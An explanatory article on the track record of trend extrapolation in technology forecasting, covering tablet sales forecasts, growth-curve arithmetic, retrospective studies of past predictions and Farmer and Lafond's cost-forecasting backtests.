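# The Track Record of Naive Trend Extrapolation in Consumer Technology Forecasts

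## What is naive trend extrapolation?

Naive trend extrapolation is forecasting by extending a recent trend at its present rate, without considering what drives or limits it. Analysts, companies and journalists use it, often without naming it, to predict how many people will buy a new device or how fast a chip will run in ten years. In one well-documented case, forecasters extended a trend in tablet computers too far.

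Apple released the iPad in 2010. In March 2013 the market research company IDC raised its forecast for that year's worldwide tablet shipments from 172.4 million to 190.9 million and predicted nearly 353 million for 2017, according to The Guardian's *Tablets will challenge PC sales by 2017 as Android passes iPad* (2013). By May IDC had raised its 2013 forecast again, to 229.3 million, 58.7% above the 2012 total of 144.5 million. It also predicted that tablets would outsell laptops that year and all PCs by 2015. Its 2017 forecast was now 410 million, according to CMO's *IDC trims tablet forecasts, expects wearables, 'phablets' to affect sales*. In August IDC cut its forecast by about 1%, citing competition from larger phones and wearable devices. Forrester's *Global Tablet Sales To Exceed 381 Million Units In 2017* forecast a similar total of 381 million.

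Vendors actually shipped 163.5 million tablets in 2017, down 6.5% from the year before, according to the IDC count in Display Daily's *Detachable tablets return to growth during the holiday season*. The May 2013 forecast was two and a half times the actual number. Tablets have not caught up with PCs since. In 2025, vendors shipped 151.9 million tablets, according to IDC's *Global tablet shipments rise 1.9% in 4Q25* (2026), and 284.7 million PCs, according to Ubrani and Bouchard's *2025 Holiday PC Shipments Exceed Expectations as Vendors Accelerate Inventory Purchases* (2026).

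IDC's forecast was not purely naive, because it gave reasons for growth and expected that growth to slow. One reason was that the average tablet price was falling 10.8% to $381, while a PC cost $635. In IDC's figures, the market grew by 84.8 million units, or 58.7%, between 2012 and 2013. Adding 84.8 million units every year would have produced a forecast of 569 million for 2017, and repeating the 58.7% growth would have produced about 1.45 billion. IDC assumed growth of roughly 16% a year after 2013 and still missed badly, because sales had stopped growing.

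*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) describes trend extrapolation as fitting a line or curve to past data and then extending it, and notes that success depends on choosing a suitable curve. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) adds that the forecaster has to consider the forces that shaped the trend, since old data may be a poor guide once those forces change. *Better Forecasts, Better Plans, Better Results*, a 2003 article by the forecasting consultant Vanston, gives online retail as an example. Internet use drove a rapid expansion of e-commerce firms in the 1990s, but the expansion reversed when the firms failed to make the profits that people expected. Extrapolation is naive only when the forecaster does not consider the forces behind the trend, and even then the forecast may still turn out to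 be right.

### Four things people forecast

A claim that tablets "are taking off" could refer to several different quantities, and evidence about one of them says little about the others.

One kind of trend is in performance or cost, meaning what a device can do or what it costs to do it. Vanston's examples are the number of transistors on a chip and the transmission speed of local networks, both of which rose very regularly for decades. A capability timeline, which forecasts when AI will be able to do something whether or not anyone uses it for that, is also a performance forecast.

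Adoption is how many people or firms use a technology, as distinct from what it can do. Forrester's prediction that 60% of online consumers in North America would own a tablet by 2017 was an adoption forecast. Vanston argues that knowing how quickly a market will accept a technology is often at least as valuable as knowing when it will appear.

A replacement claim is a forecast that a new product will take over the main uses of an existing one, such as the prediction that voice search would pass typing. For the forecast to come true, people have to take up the new product and also give up the old one. Sales figures may not show whether they have given up the old one, since a household that buys a tablet and keeps its laptop still adds to tablet shipments. Replacement does happen, though. Vanston reports that his own firm projected in 1987 that mobile phones would seriously compete with landlines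 in the United States by the late 1990s. The common view then was that mobile calls would stay too expensive to be more than a supplement. By 2000 there were more than 100 million US subscribers, and many of them had dropped their landlines. Vanston is a consultant describing his own success, which is a reason for some caution. His firm also reasoned from Americans' attachment to mobility and not from a sales curve, so the forecast was not an extrapolation.

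The remaining kind of forecast concerns economic effects, such as changes in output per worker, jobs or prices. Forrester expected businesses to make 18% of tablet purchases by 2017. To predict an economic effect from that figure, a forecaster would also have to estimate how much more work an employee gets done with a tablet, which can't be determined from shipment counts.

### Three shapes and one worked example

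Suppose that 2% of households own a product in year 0 and 4% own it in year 2. What share will own it in year 10?

A linear trend grows by the same amount each year. Ownership rose by two percentage points in two years, or one point a year, so the forecast for year 10 is 2 + 10 × 1 = 12%.

An exponential trend grows by the same percentage each year. Ownership doubled in two years, so at that rate it would double five times in ten years, reaching 2% × 2⁵ = 64% in year 10.

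An S-curve is growth that starts slowly, speeds up, then levels off at a ceiling. The ceiling is the level at which the curve flattens, such as the share of households that will ever own the product. The most common S-curve is the logistic curve, which Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, write as a rule for growth:

growth per year = k × (1 − y/L) × y

Here y is the current share, L is the ceiling and k is the initial growth rate. When y is tiny compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As y nears L, the bracket and the growth both shrink towards zero.

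Suppose ownership follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 30%, starting at 2% in year 0 and reaching 4% in year 2. On this curve, the ratio of households that own the product to households that will eventually own it but do not yet grows by a constant factor over equal periods. The ratio is 2/28, or 0.071, in year 0 and 4/26, or 0.154, in year 2, so it grows by a factor of 2.154 every two years. In year 10, after five such periods, it is 0.071 × 2.154⁵, or about 3.31. Ownership is then 30 × 3.31/4.31, or about 23%.

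| Year | Linear | Exponential | S-curve with a 30% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 4 | 6% | 8% | 7.5% |
| 6 | 8% | 16% | 12.5% |
| 8 | 10% | 32% | 18.2% |
| 10 | 12% | 64% | 23.0% |

All three curves must fit both observations exactly. A straight line can be drawn through any two points, and an exponential curve through any two positive ones. The logistic curve has three unknowns, so two points cannot determine it, and the 30% ceiling had to come from somewhere else. A logistic curve through the same 2% and 4% reaches 34% in year 10 if the ceiling is 60%, but 9.7% if the ceiling is 10%. The forecast depends mostly on the ceiling, which is hard to estimate from early sales.

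A third observation may not distinguish the candidates, which stand at 6%, 7.5% and 8% in year 4. A survey of 1,000 households that finds 7.5% has a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points, so its result is consistent with all three. The same ambiguity arises with AI. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve with its turning point already past to data that the evaluation group METR had read as exponential, though METR's later data show faster growth.

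### Which straight line?

"Straight-line extrapolation" has two meanings, and people who argue about it are sometimes using different ones. On an ordinary chart, equal vertical distances represent equal amounts, so a straight line is a linear trend. On a logarithmic chart, they represent equal ratios, so the step from 2% to 4% is as tall as the step from 32% to 64%, and a straight line is an exponential trend. Vanston recommends using a logarithmic chart for performance data because basic measures of a new technology usually improve by a steady percentage. Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, is a straight line only on a logarithmic chart.

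In the household example, a "straight-line forecast" for year 10 could be 12% on an ordinary scale or 64% on a logarithmic one. If the product follows the S-curve to 30%, the true figure is 23%, so the first forecast is 11 points too low and the second 41 points too high. Early forecasts of products that spread along an S-curve usually miss in this way. Yearly gains grow for a while, so the ordinary line comes out too low, but the percentage growth rate falls throughout, so the logarithmic line comes out too high. People can therefore both underrate exponential growth and get carried away by it when forecasting the same product.

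The two errors sometimes point in the same direction. A forecaster who draws an ordinary straight line through years 6 and 8, when this product is spreading fastest, would predict 52% ownership in year 20, but by then the curve has flattened just under 30%. Both lines would also have been far too high for tablets. Vanston plotted the annual sales of several consumer electronics products and found that in every case sales grew impressively at first, then growth slowed sharply.

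### Terms for checking a forecast

A backtest makes a forecast using only old data and compares it with what happened next. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) describes two ways to run one. The tester can pick a single cut-off date and forecast everything after it, or move the cut-off forward step by step and make a new forecast each time, which yields many tests from one series. The danger is leakage, which occurs when the forecast uses knowledge of the later data. A backtest of the household example from year 2 is invalid if the tester chose the 30% ceiling by looking up the year 20 figure.

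Selection bias arises when a sample includes the technologies that succeeded and leaves out the rest. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) gives the textbook parallel of damaged aircraft, where investigators see only the damage that planes survived. The paper finds a related effect in questions on the forecasting platform Metaculus, where the record includes events that have already happened but omits those still pending. Studies of how products spread have the same problem when they collect the curves for radio, colour television and mobile phones, because nobody plots curves for products that failed within a couple of years.

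Forecasts are calibrated when events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, for example. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts with probabilities attached. A single number, such as 410 million tablets, can be checked for accuracy but not for calibration, because it comes with no stated confidence.

Adoption friction is anything that delays or limits use of a technology that already works, such as switching costs, social norms or missing content. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026), which draws on the sociologist Everett Rogers, also lists communication channels and critical mass (enough users for others to follow) as factors in whether an innovation spreads. Adoption lag is the time between a technology working and its being widely used. High-definition television had a long adoption lag. In 1993, Vanston's firm forecast that the industry would agree on standards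 in about two years, that 1% of US households would own a set around 2000, and that ownership would then follow the path of colour television. By early 2003, an estimated 1% to 2% of households owned one.

### The forecast to beat

In statistics, a "naive forecast" is even simpler than a naive trend extrapolation because it assumes the next value will equal the last one. In the household example, the naive forecast for year 10 is 4%. The drift method, which extends the average past change, gives the same 12% as linear extrapolation.

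These forecasts are crude but useful as a baseline. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad survey of the field, notes that meteorologists get credit only when they beat the prediction that tomorrow's weather will match today's. Hewamalage and colleagues explain why such a baseline is sometimes very hard to beat. In a random walk, each value is the last one plus an unpredictable step that averages zero, so the best forecast in theory is no change, and any method that seems to beat it does so by luck. They complain that papers at leading AI conferences still skip the comparison or choose an unsuitable one.

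Professional forecasts often do no better than assuming no change. *Low-hanging fruit*, a textbook chapter on simple methods, cites Morlidge's finding that this was true of half the forecasts in a group of businesses. *4Cast Lab* (2026), a paper on an open-source forecasting app, tested ten models on 59 series from a public forecasting competition against a simple benchmark, which was no-change in about 90% of cases. Finding a model that worked in hindsight was much easier than choosing one in advance. At 12 steps ahead, at least one of the ten models beat the benchmark in 68% of the series, but the model the app had picked beforehand, using past data alone, beat it in only 36%, and by a statistically significant margin in 8%.

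Sophisticated models can, however, beat a straight line when they have a long history with regular patterns to learn from, which a product with two years of sales lacks. *fev-bench* (2025) compares modern forecasting models, many of them pretrained on large collections of series, with the simple methods. On the smaller version of the benchmark, the best model, Chronos-2, cut error by 51% relative to a baseline that repeats the value from the same season in the previous cycle. Drift did 36% worse than that baseline and ranked last of all the methods.

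## How accurate were past technology forecasts when someone checked?

Researchers who judged old technology forecasts one by one report success rates from a few per cent to well over 80%. Much of that range comes from which forecasts they picked and how they scored them. IDC's forecast of 410 million tablets can be checked against shipment counts, but most forecasts are stated in words, and someone has to decide whether they came true. For example, no count can settle whether businesses were using computers "pervasively" by 2000.

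### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) reviewed the list in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* and found that fewer than half had arrived in time.

Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that Albright recruited eight experts from industry and universities, who independently marked the forecasts from 1 to 5. A 1 ("Bingo") meant a remarkable prediction that had materialised, a 2 meant a good one that had, a 3 meant "not yet", a 4 meant wrong, and a 5 meant "What were they thinking?" A forecast counted as accurate if its average mark was 2 or lower, and about 45% passed. The rule was fairly strict, since a forecast with seven 2s and one 3 averaged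 2.125 and failed.

The judges gave their highest ratings to forecasts of cheap high-capacity communication, pervasive business use of computers, and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. They gave their lowest to human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining, and cheap ground-based missile defence. They agreed most on clear forecasts, such as satellite broadcasts, and least on ambiguous ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". They also differed greatly in how many of the 100 innovations they thought had happened.

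Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields and found that about 80% of those in computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. He attributes the difference to steady trends in cost and capability that were already visible in 1967.

In his review for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Muehlhauser accepted Albright's scoring and asked how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their main list of 100. They also listed 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If those 25 were less likely than the main 100, Kahn and Wiener must have thought each of the 100 was more than 83% likely. Only about 45% of the 100 came true, so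 Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident.

The Brier score, a standard measure for probability forecasts, shows how much that confidence hurt accuracy. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better. Someone who gave a 90% chance to each of 100 events, of which 45 happened, would score 0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45, which is worse than the 0.25 anyone could get by giving every event a 50% chance.

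This reading of Kahn and Wiener is disputable because they also wrote that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser thinks that remark applies to the book's broad scenarios, not its list of innovations. He is more cautious about whether 45% is a good hit rate. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same 100 innovations were, so nobody knows how hard they were to predict.

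### Which methods did best?

Fye et al. (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested whether some ways of forecasting work better than others. They coded forecasts from many sources on nine attributes, including forecasting method and time horizon (how far ahead the forecast looked). Only method and time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods and when they had shorter horizons. Forecasts about computers and robots were also more accurate than the rest, but Fye et al. could not explain why from their data.

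A forecast counted as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted date. For a forecast made in 1990 about 2000, that means any year from 1997 to 2003. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that 38–39% of forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years and 14% at 11 years or more. The longer forecasts did worse even though the rule allowed them a wider window.

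Fye's co-author Carie Mullins extended the work in 2012 for the US Defense Department. According to a summary by the website New Space Economy, analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, judged 2,092 of them specific enough to assess, and checked 1,055 against later evidence. Forecasts from numerical trends again had the highest success rates. Six of the eight methods beat a theoretical random guess by a statistically significant margin. The team could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would succeed, so a forecast's method, time horizon and field still left most of the variation in success unexplained.

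Open Philanthropy then commissioned a follow-up on forecasts of ten years or more, in economics, population, energy and the environment as well as technology. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, drew 769 forecasts from 16 documents, including *The Year 2000* and the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth*, and analysed 423 of them statistically. Forecasts based on trend analysis were again more accurate than those based on expert opinion. Forecasts of ten years, 11 to 20 years and more than 20 years were about equally accurate. This is compatible with the earlier finding on horizon, because Fye and colleagues compared short forecasts with long ones and the 2018 sample had no short ones. In both studies, forecasters overestimated the time an event would take about as often as they underestimated it.

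These results favour trend extrapolation, but forecasters chose their own methods, and they tend to extrapolate where somebody has kept good records. Mullins verified 57% of the assessable forecasts in 2018 and dropped the rest for lack of time or evidence. Forecasts about well-measured quantities are easier to verify and possibly easier to make, so some of the accuracy attributed to extrapolation may be due to the subjects it was applied to. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) argues more generally that very few studies allow a confident inference about what caused the accuracy. He also doubts the comparisons with random guessing. In Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, each question came with a fixed set of answers, so a random guess about whether a country's borders would expand, shrink or stay the same was right a third of the time. A forecast that reliable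 weather predictions will be in use by 1988 has no such set of answers.

### Whether it happens and when it happens

Fye and colleagues also found that expert judgement produced the highest number of forecasts whose events came true, although quantitative methods were the most accurate. These results are compatible because they use different measures, which Mullins calls realization and success. A forecast is realized if the event has happened by the time of checking, and successful only if the event happened close to the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 is both realized and successful if the event came in 1998, but only realized if it came in 2006.

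Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether an event will occur and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. To illustrate, suppose that experts and trend analysts each make ten forecasts. Eight of the experts' events eventually happen, but only three within the forecast window. Six of the analysts' events happen, five of them on time. The experts score higher on realization, which counts every event that eventually happens, while the analysts score higher on success, which counts only those that happen on time.

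Experts may predict what will happen better than when because they know what laboratories are working on and what is physically feasible, while the date also depends on funding, regulation and buyers. Extrapolating a trend does produce a date, the year in which the trend line crosses some threshold. Checking only whether forecasts were eventually realized also favors the forecaster, because a forecast with no deadline can always still come true. The longer the checker waits, the more forecasts count as successes.

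The two measures can disagree about the same product, depending on what the forecaster claimed. In Mullins's example, a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 counts as realized, because someone had developed one by then, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by 2010 does not.

### Military technology and the 76% score

The highest scores in this literature come from Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory. They collected forecasts about 2020 that five sources had made in the 1990s: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a scholarly book, an Army study and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. They extracted 81 statements about ground warfare from these sources, such as "a tank munition will be laser-guided". Ten senior Army scientists rated the accuracy of statements in their own fields from 0 to 1, so each statement had four to ten judges.

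A statement counted as entirely true if, in any technologically developed country, the system had passed its tests and demonstrations, was on sale, or was in use even experimentally. The average score was 0.76. About 81% of statements scored at least half, and 89% pointed to a direction in which research had advanced and was continuing. The last standard is very lenient, since a weapon that nobody has managed to build can meet it.

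Kott and Perconti note that their figure of 0.76 is far higher than the 14% in Fye and colleagues' study, partly because the two studies scored forecasts differently. Under Fye and colleagues' 30% rule, a forecast made in 1995 about 2020 succeeds only if the event happens between mid-2012 and mid-2027. A weapon that arrived in 2005 would count as a miss under that rule but as a hit for Kott and Perconti, who asked only whether it existed by 2020.

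Other choices affected the score. Kott and Perconti threw out statements too vague to assess and deleted the hedges from the rest, so "it is possible, if research succeeds, that X will be available" became "X will be available". They also pooled forecasters who contradicted one another. The list includes a forecast that an electromagnetic gun would operate on an aerial gunship and another that no ground or air platform would have electromagnetic guns, so at least one of the two was almost bound to be right.

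The split between fields resembles Albright's. The 38 statements about sensing, computing, communications and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, and the 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. With a pass mark of 0.5, 36 of the 38 information statements passed, compared with 30 of the 43 physical ones, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.0044).

Their scoring deliberately leaves out adoption. They argue that how widely an army fields a weapon depends on politics and on whether there is a war, and that a measure of adoption "unduly conflates technology maturity with market and competitive conditions". That choice is sensible for military planning, but the success of consumer products depends mostly on market and competitive conditions. The 76% therefore applies to capability forecasts and is little evidence of whether people will buy a product.

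Among the earlier studies they review, the TechCast project comes closest to a test of adoption. Its forecasters predicted when a technology would reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. At ten-year horizons, typical errors ranged from three years in one direction to one year in the other. That is a good record, but the project reported it about itself, and experts seem to have judged when a technology had reached 30%.

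### The dispute over famous futurists

Peter Diamandis, who co-founded Singularity University with the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, has written that 86% of Kurzweil's predictions were right. He counted 115 of 147 as correct and 12 more as "essentially correct", meaning they were off by a year or two. The engineer and blogger Dan Luu rated 59 predictions from the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited and found that four of them, or 7%, had come true as written.

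Luu scored other well-known futurists in the same way, taking names from Wikipedia's list to avoid choosing them himself. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% on the part of his 1997 book *Visions* that Luu read, and the business futurist Patrick Dixon got 10% on *Futurewise* (1998). Several others, including Alvin Toffler, were too vague to score.

Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reached a milder verdict about a different group, the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics replied that nobody can foresee such things. He therefore commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to check the three writers' predictions. He chose them because they were famous for their stories, not for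 successful predictions. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and hired contractors to help score the predictions it found.

Karnofsky's percentages leave out the predictions that Arb marked as ambiguous or near misses. Luu objects that a near miss is still a miss. Arb counted both kinds together, so the exact effect of the near misses can't be calculated from its counts, but counting them all as misses gives the lowest possible score.

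| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, leaving out the middle group | Right, counting the middle group as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Treating near misses as strictly as possible lowers the scores by three to ten percentage points, far too little to bring them down to Kurzweil's 7%. Luu accepts that the three writers would still score well above the futurists on his list. He also objects to what Arb counted as a prediction and what it counted as right. One passage by one of the writers that Arb marked "unambiguously right" consists of questions about whether computers might spoil professional sport. Arb gave the same mark to a prediction that the consequences of pollution would become more apparent. Luu would have left out the questions and any statement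 that something "may well" happen, since such a statement can't turn out false.

The treatment of dates was also lenient. Most of the writers' predictions had none, and Arb generally assigned those the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Of the 458 predictions in the table, only 25 were about what technology could do, had a definite date, and were difficult, meaning they went beyond the expectations of the time. Eleven of the 25 were right, seven were wrong and seven fell in between. That is a respectable record, but the sample is too small to support strong conclusions.

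A small replication suggests that scorers can disagree even when they use the same scale. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer had AI models extract and score the predictions in one of Asimov's articles, using Arb's three-point scale. Ten predictions matched ones in Arb's set, and seven of those received the same score. The models were generally harsher than Arb, even after Spicer adjusted the instructions to bring the scores closer.

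Luu's grading of the programmer Steve Yegge shows the effect of leniency most directly, because Luu graded the same predictions both ways. Of the nine predictions Yegge made in 2004, Luu counted 4.5 (50%) as right when reading them as written, and between seven and eight when giving credit for being roughly right about the direction of events.

Karnofsky and Luu also disagree about Kurzweil. Karnofsky relied on an exercise in which volunteers from the online forum LessWrong rated Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 and 2019. In the 2019 set, 52% of the ratings were "false", and "false or weakly false" outnumbered "true or weakly true" by almost three to one. Karnofsky called the overall record "mediocre" to "fine". Luu replied that adding up ratings makes no sense when volunteers could skip any question. He averaged the ratings for each prediction instead, and only 3 of the 105 predictions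 rounded to "true".

Luu is right about the skipped questions, but averaging moves predictions from both ends of the scale into the middle, because an average rounds to "true" or "false" only when nearly every rater agrees. By Luu's method, 32 of the 105 predictions (30%) count as "false", compared with 52% of the individual ratings. Quoting only the 3% therefore makes the record look worse than it was. By either measure, Kurzweil's false predictions far outnumbered the true ones.

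The difficulty of the predictions matters as much as the grading. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled public bets, but Luu explains that Caplan mostly takes the safe side of bets that other people should not have offered. Kurzweil made many wild predictions, which might excuse a low score if some of them had come true. Luu found that his correct predictions were mostly dull, such as that cochlear implants would be in widespread use by 2019. Among the predictions Arb rated hardest, Asimov was right on 10 of 21, Clarke on 14 of 24, and Heinlein on 1 of 17.

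Karnofsky and Luu differ more in tone than in substance. Karnofsky claims only that thoughtful amateurs get perhaps 40–50% of interesting long-range predictions right, which he thinks is enough to make such forecasts worth hearing. Luu's claim is about a particular way forecasts go wrong, and is more relevant to naive trend extrapolation.

In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year and would be gaining more than a year every year within a decade. Luu found that the actual gain was about 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and that growth had been roughly linear or slowing. Dixon was roughly right that phone lines would get much cheaper, but he wrongly concluded that people would buy a great many of them for their homes by 2005. These are one reader's assessments of a few authors, and Luu acknowledges that he chose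 his examples of accurate forecasters from memory. No scorer in this dispute compared the forecasts with a simple trend line on the same questions.

### What a forecast needs in order to be scorable

Scorers differed in how they treated forecasts hedged with words like "possible" and "perhaps". Kott and Perconti removed the hedge and scored the claim as firm, while Mullins and Luu excluded such statements. Arb scored at least one statement that something "may well" happen as right. The same hedged forecast could therefore be scored in one review and left out of another.

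Muehlhauser's examples show that vague nouns and adjectives also make forecasts hard to check. A 1964 forecast predicted that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which it came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. In contrast, a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 can be checked with one measurement. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. A 1980 forecast said that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the available sources did not cover that year, so the checkers had to fill the gap with guesswork.

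The claim that smart glasses will replace phones has all of these problems. "Replace" could mean that more people buy glasses than phones in a year, that more people own them, or that people do most of their messaging, browsing and photography on them. The claim gives no country or date. A scorable version would be "In 2030, adults in the United States will spend more time per day using smart glasses than using phones, according to a named annual survey; probability 5%." The forecaster should also name a second source in case the survey stops, since Muehlhauser notes that an agency may no longer measure something reliably by the time the forecast is due.

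Without a stated probability, a 45% hit rate could come from a humble forecaster who expected half the predictions to fail or from overconfident ones like Kahn and Wiener. Judging a forecast also requires a baseline, such as a simple extrapolation of current use or a poll of well-informed people taken on the day of the forecast. Muehlhauser found that old forecasting exercises almost never have a baseline, and that nobody connected with even the most prominent ones seems to have gone back to check the predictions.

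A forecast that comes true after its deadline counts as a miss. The State of AI Report's *Predictions* page, for example, grades the report's annual forecasts after a year. In 2023 the report predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single AI model. It graded this a miss a year later, but the prediction has since come true. The report still defends the deadline, because without one a forecast could never be graded wrong.

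Longer deadlines with regular reviews are one way round this. On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with dates running to 2050. *Predictions Scorecard* (Brooks, 2019) was the first of his yearly reviews. He leaves the original post unedited and puts updates in a new column, so his misses stay on the record.

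## How well do straight lines predict a technology's cost and performance?

Trends in unit cost have been regular enough that researchers can estimate a forecast's likely error in advance. Such trends may also explain why about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's computing and communication forecasts came true. However, reviewers of old predictions could score only what people had chosen to publish, whereas a backtest can use the same method to make every forecast that the historical data allow.

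### Farmer and Lafond's test

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost records for 66 technologies, mostly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute. The records cover chemicals, energy, computer hardware, DNA sequencing, household goods and food. Farmer and Lafond kept the 53 technologies whose costs had fallen at a statistically significant rate.

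They first took the natural logarithm of each cost, after adjusting for inflation, so that a steady percentage fall becomes a straight line. A drop of 0.1 in log cost is a fall of about 10%. They treated log cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + noise

Here μ is the drift, or average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall, and K is the standard deviation of the noise, a random yearly shock. In this model shocks are permanent, so if a shortage pushes the cost up this year, the next forecast starts from the higher level. The more traditional method fits a regression line through all the past points and assumes costs will return to it. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially for forecasts a few years ahead.

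To estimate the drift, they subtracted the log cost at the start of a short window from the log cost at the end, then divided by the number of years between. If a component cost $200 in 2010 and $121 in 2015, its log cost fell from 5.298 to 4.796, or about 0.1 a year. Extending that drift to 2025 gives a log cost of 3.79, which is $44. The prices between 2010 and 2015 do not affect this forecast, but they show how noisy the series is.

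Farmer and Lafond then repeated the exercise for every technology, forecasting from each year with at least five yearly changes before it to every later year in the record. A 22-year series yields 136 forecasts this way. The 53 series yielded 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for 20 years ahead or less.

The main forecasts used five yearly changes because a short window allows many forecasts, but errors shrank as the window lengthened to 16 years, the longest that could be tested on a reasonable number of series. This is some evidence that each technology's rate of improvement is fairly stable, since old data would be a poor guide if the rate kept changing.

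### How far off is a typical forecast?

A forecast made this way can go wrong for two reasons. One is that new shocks accumulate. Each year's shock has variance K², so h years of independent shocks have variance hK². The other is that the forecaster has misjudged the drift. An average of m yearly changes has variance K²/m, and extending it for h years multiplies the mistake by h and its variance by h². Adding the two gives the formula:

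error variance = K² × (h + h²/m)

If a technology has yearly noise of 0.1 in log cost, a ten-year forecast from five years of data has a variance of 0.01 × (10 + 100/5) = 0.3 and a standard deviation of √0.3, or about 0.55. Converting back from logarithms gives a factor of e^0.55, or about 1.7, so the actual cost should lie between the forecast divided by 1.7 and the forecast multiplied by 1.7 about two-thirds of the time. With 20 years of data, the factor falls to about 1.5.

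| Years ahead | Error factor, 5 years of data | Error factor, 20 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.37 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 1.73 | 1.47 |
| 20 | 2.72 | 1.88 |

Extra data barely help a one-year forecast, because nearly all of the error comes from next year's shock. They help a 20-year forecast a great deal, because an error in the estimated trend compounds over time. Even with unlimited data, the ten-year error factor would still be about 1.4.

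These figures assume that the forecaster knows the noise level and that each year's shock is independent of the last. When Farmer and Lafond compared the formula with their 6,391 forecasts, errors grew with the horizon roughly as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. They attribute this to shocks that persist, so that one year of unusually slow progress tends to follow another. Doubling the variance in the example raises the ten-year factors to about 2.2 and 1.7.

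The explanation may be incomplete, because Farmer and Lafond needed a persistence parameter of 0.63 to match the observed errors, while the average they measured directly in the cost series was about 0.25. They acknowledge that most of their series are too short to measure persistence well. With a value of 0.63, errors from all the technologies and horizons fitted a single predicted distribution. Beyond 11 years there was some evidence of bias, with progress slightly slower than the forecasts.

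They applied the method to solar panels, whose price had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980 to $0.82 per watt in 2013. Their central forecast was that this rate would continue, with about a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Extending the line to 2023 gives about $0.30 per watt in 2013 dollars. The actual 2023 price was about $0.26 in 2020 dollars (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026, *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*), which is slightly less in 2013 dollars. Prices therefore fell somewhat faster than the line implied, but the miss was well within the expected error.

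### Should the trend run over time or over production?

In this literature, "Moore's law" means that the cost of any technology falls by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936, holds that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production (the total number of units ever made) doubles.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared six laws, including Wright's and Moore's, on 62 technologies with 10 to 39 years of data each. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate. The square root of the logarithmic error typically grew by about 0.025 for each additional year of forecast horizon. Forecast errors differed about ten times more between technologies than between laws.

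The more elaborate laws did not improve the forecasts. One, which combined time and cumulative production, fitted past data well, but its errors on later data were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Another, which combined cumulative and annual production, did worse than Wright's law at long horizons. When the history is short, extra parameters can fit random variation in the data, which then distorts the forecast.

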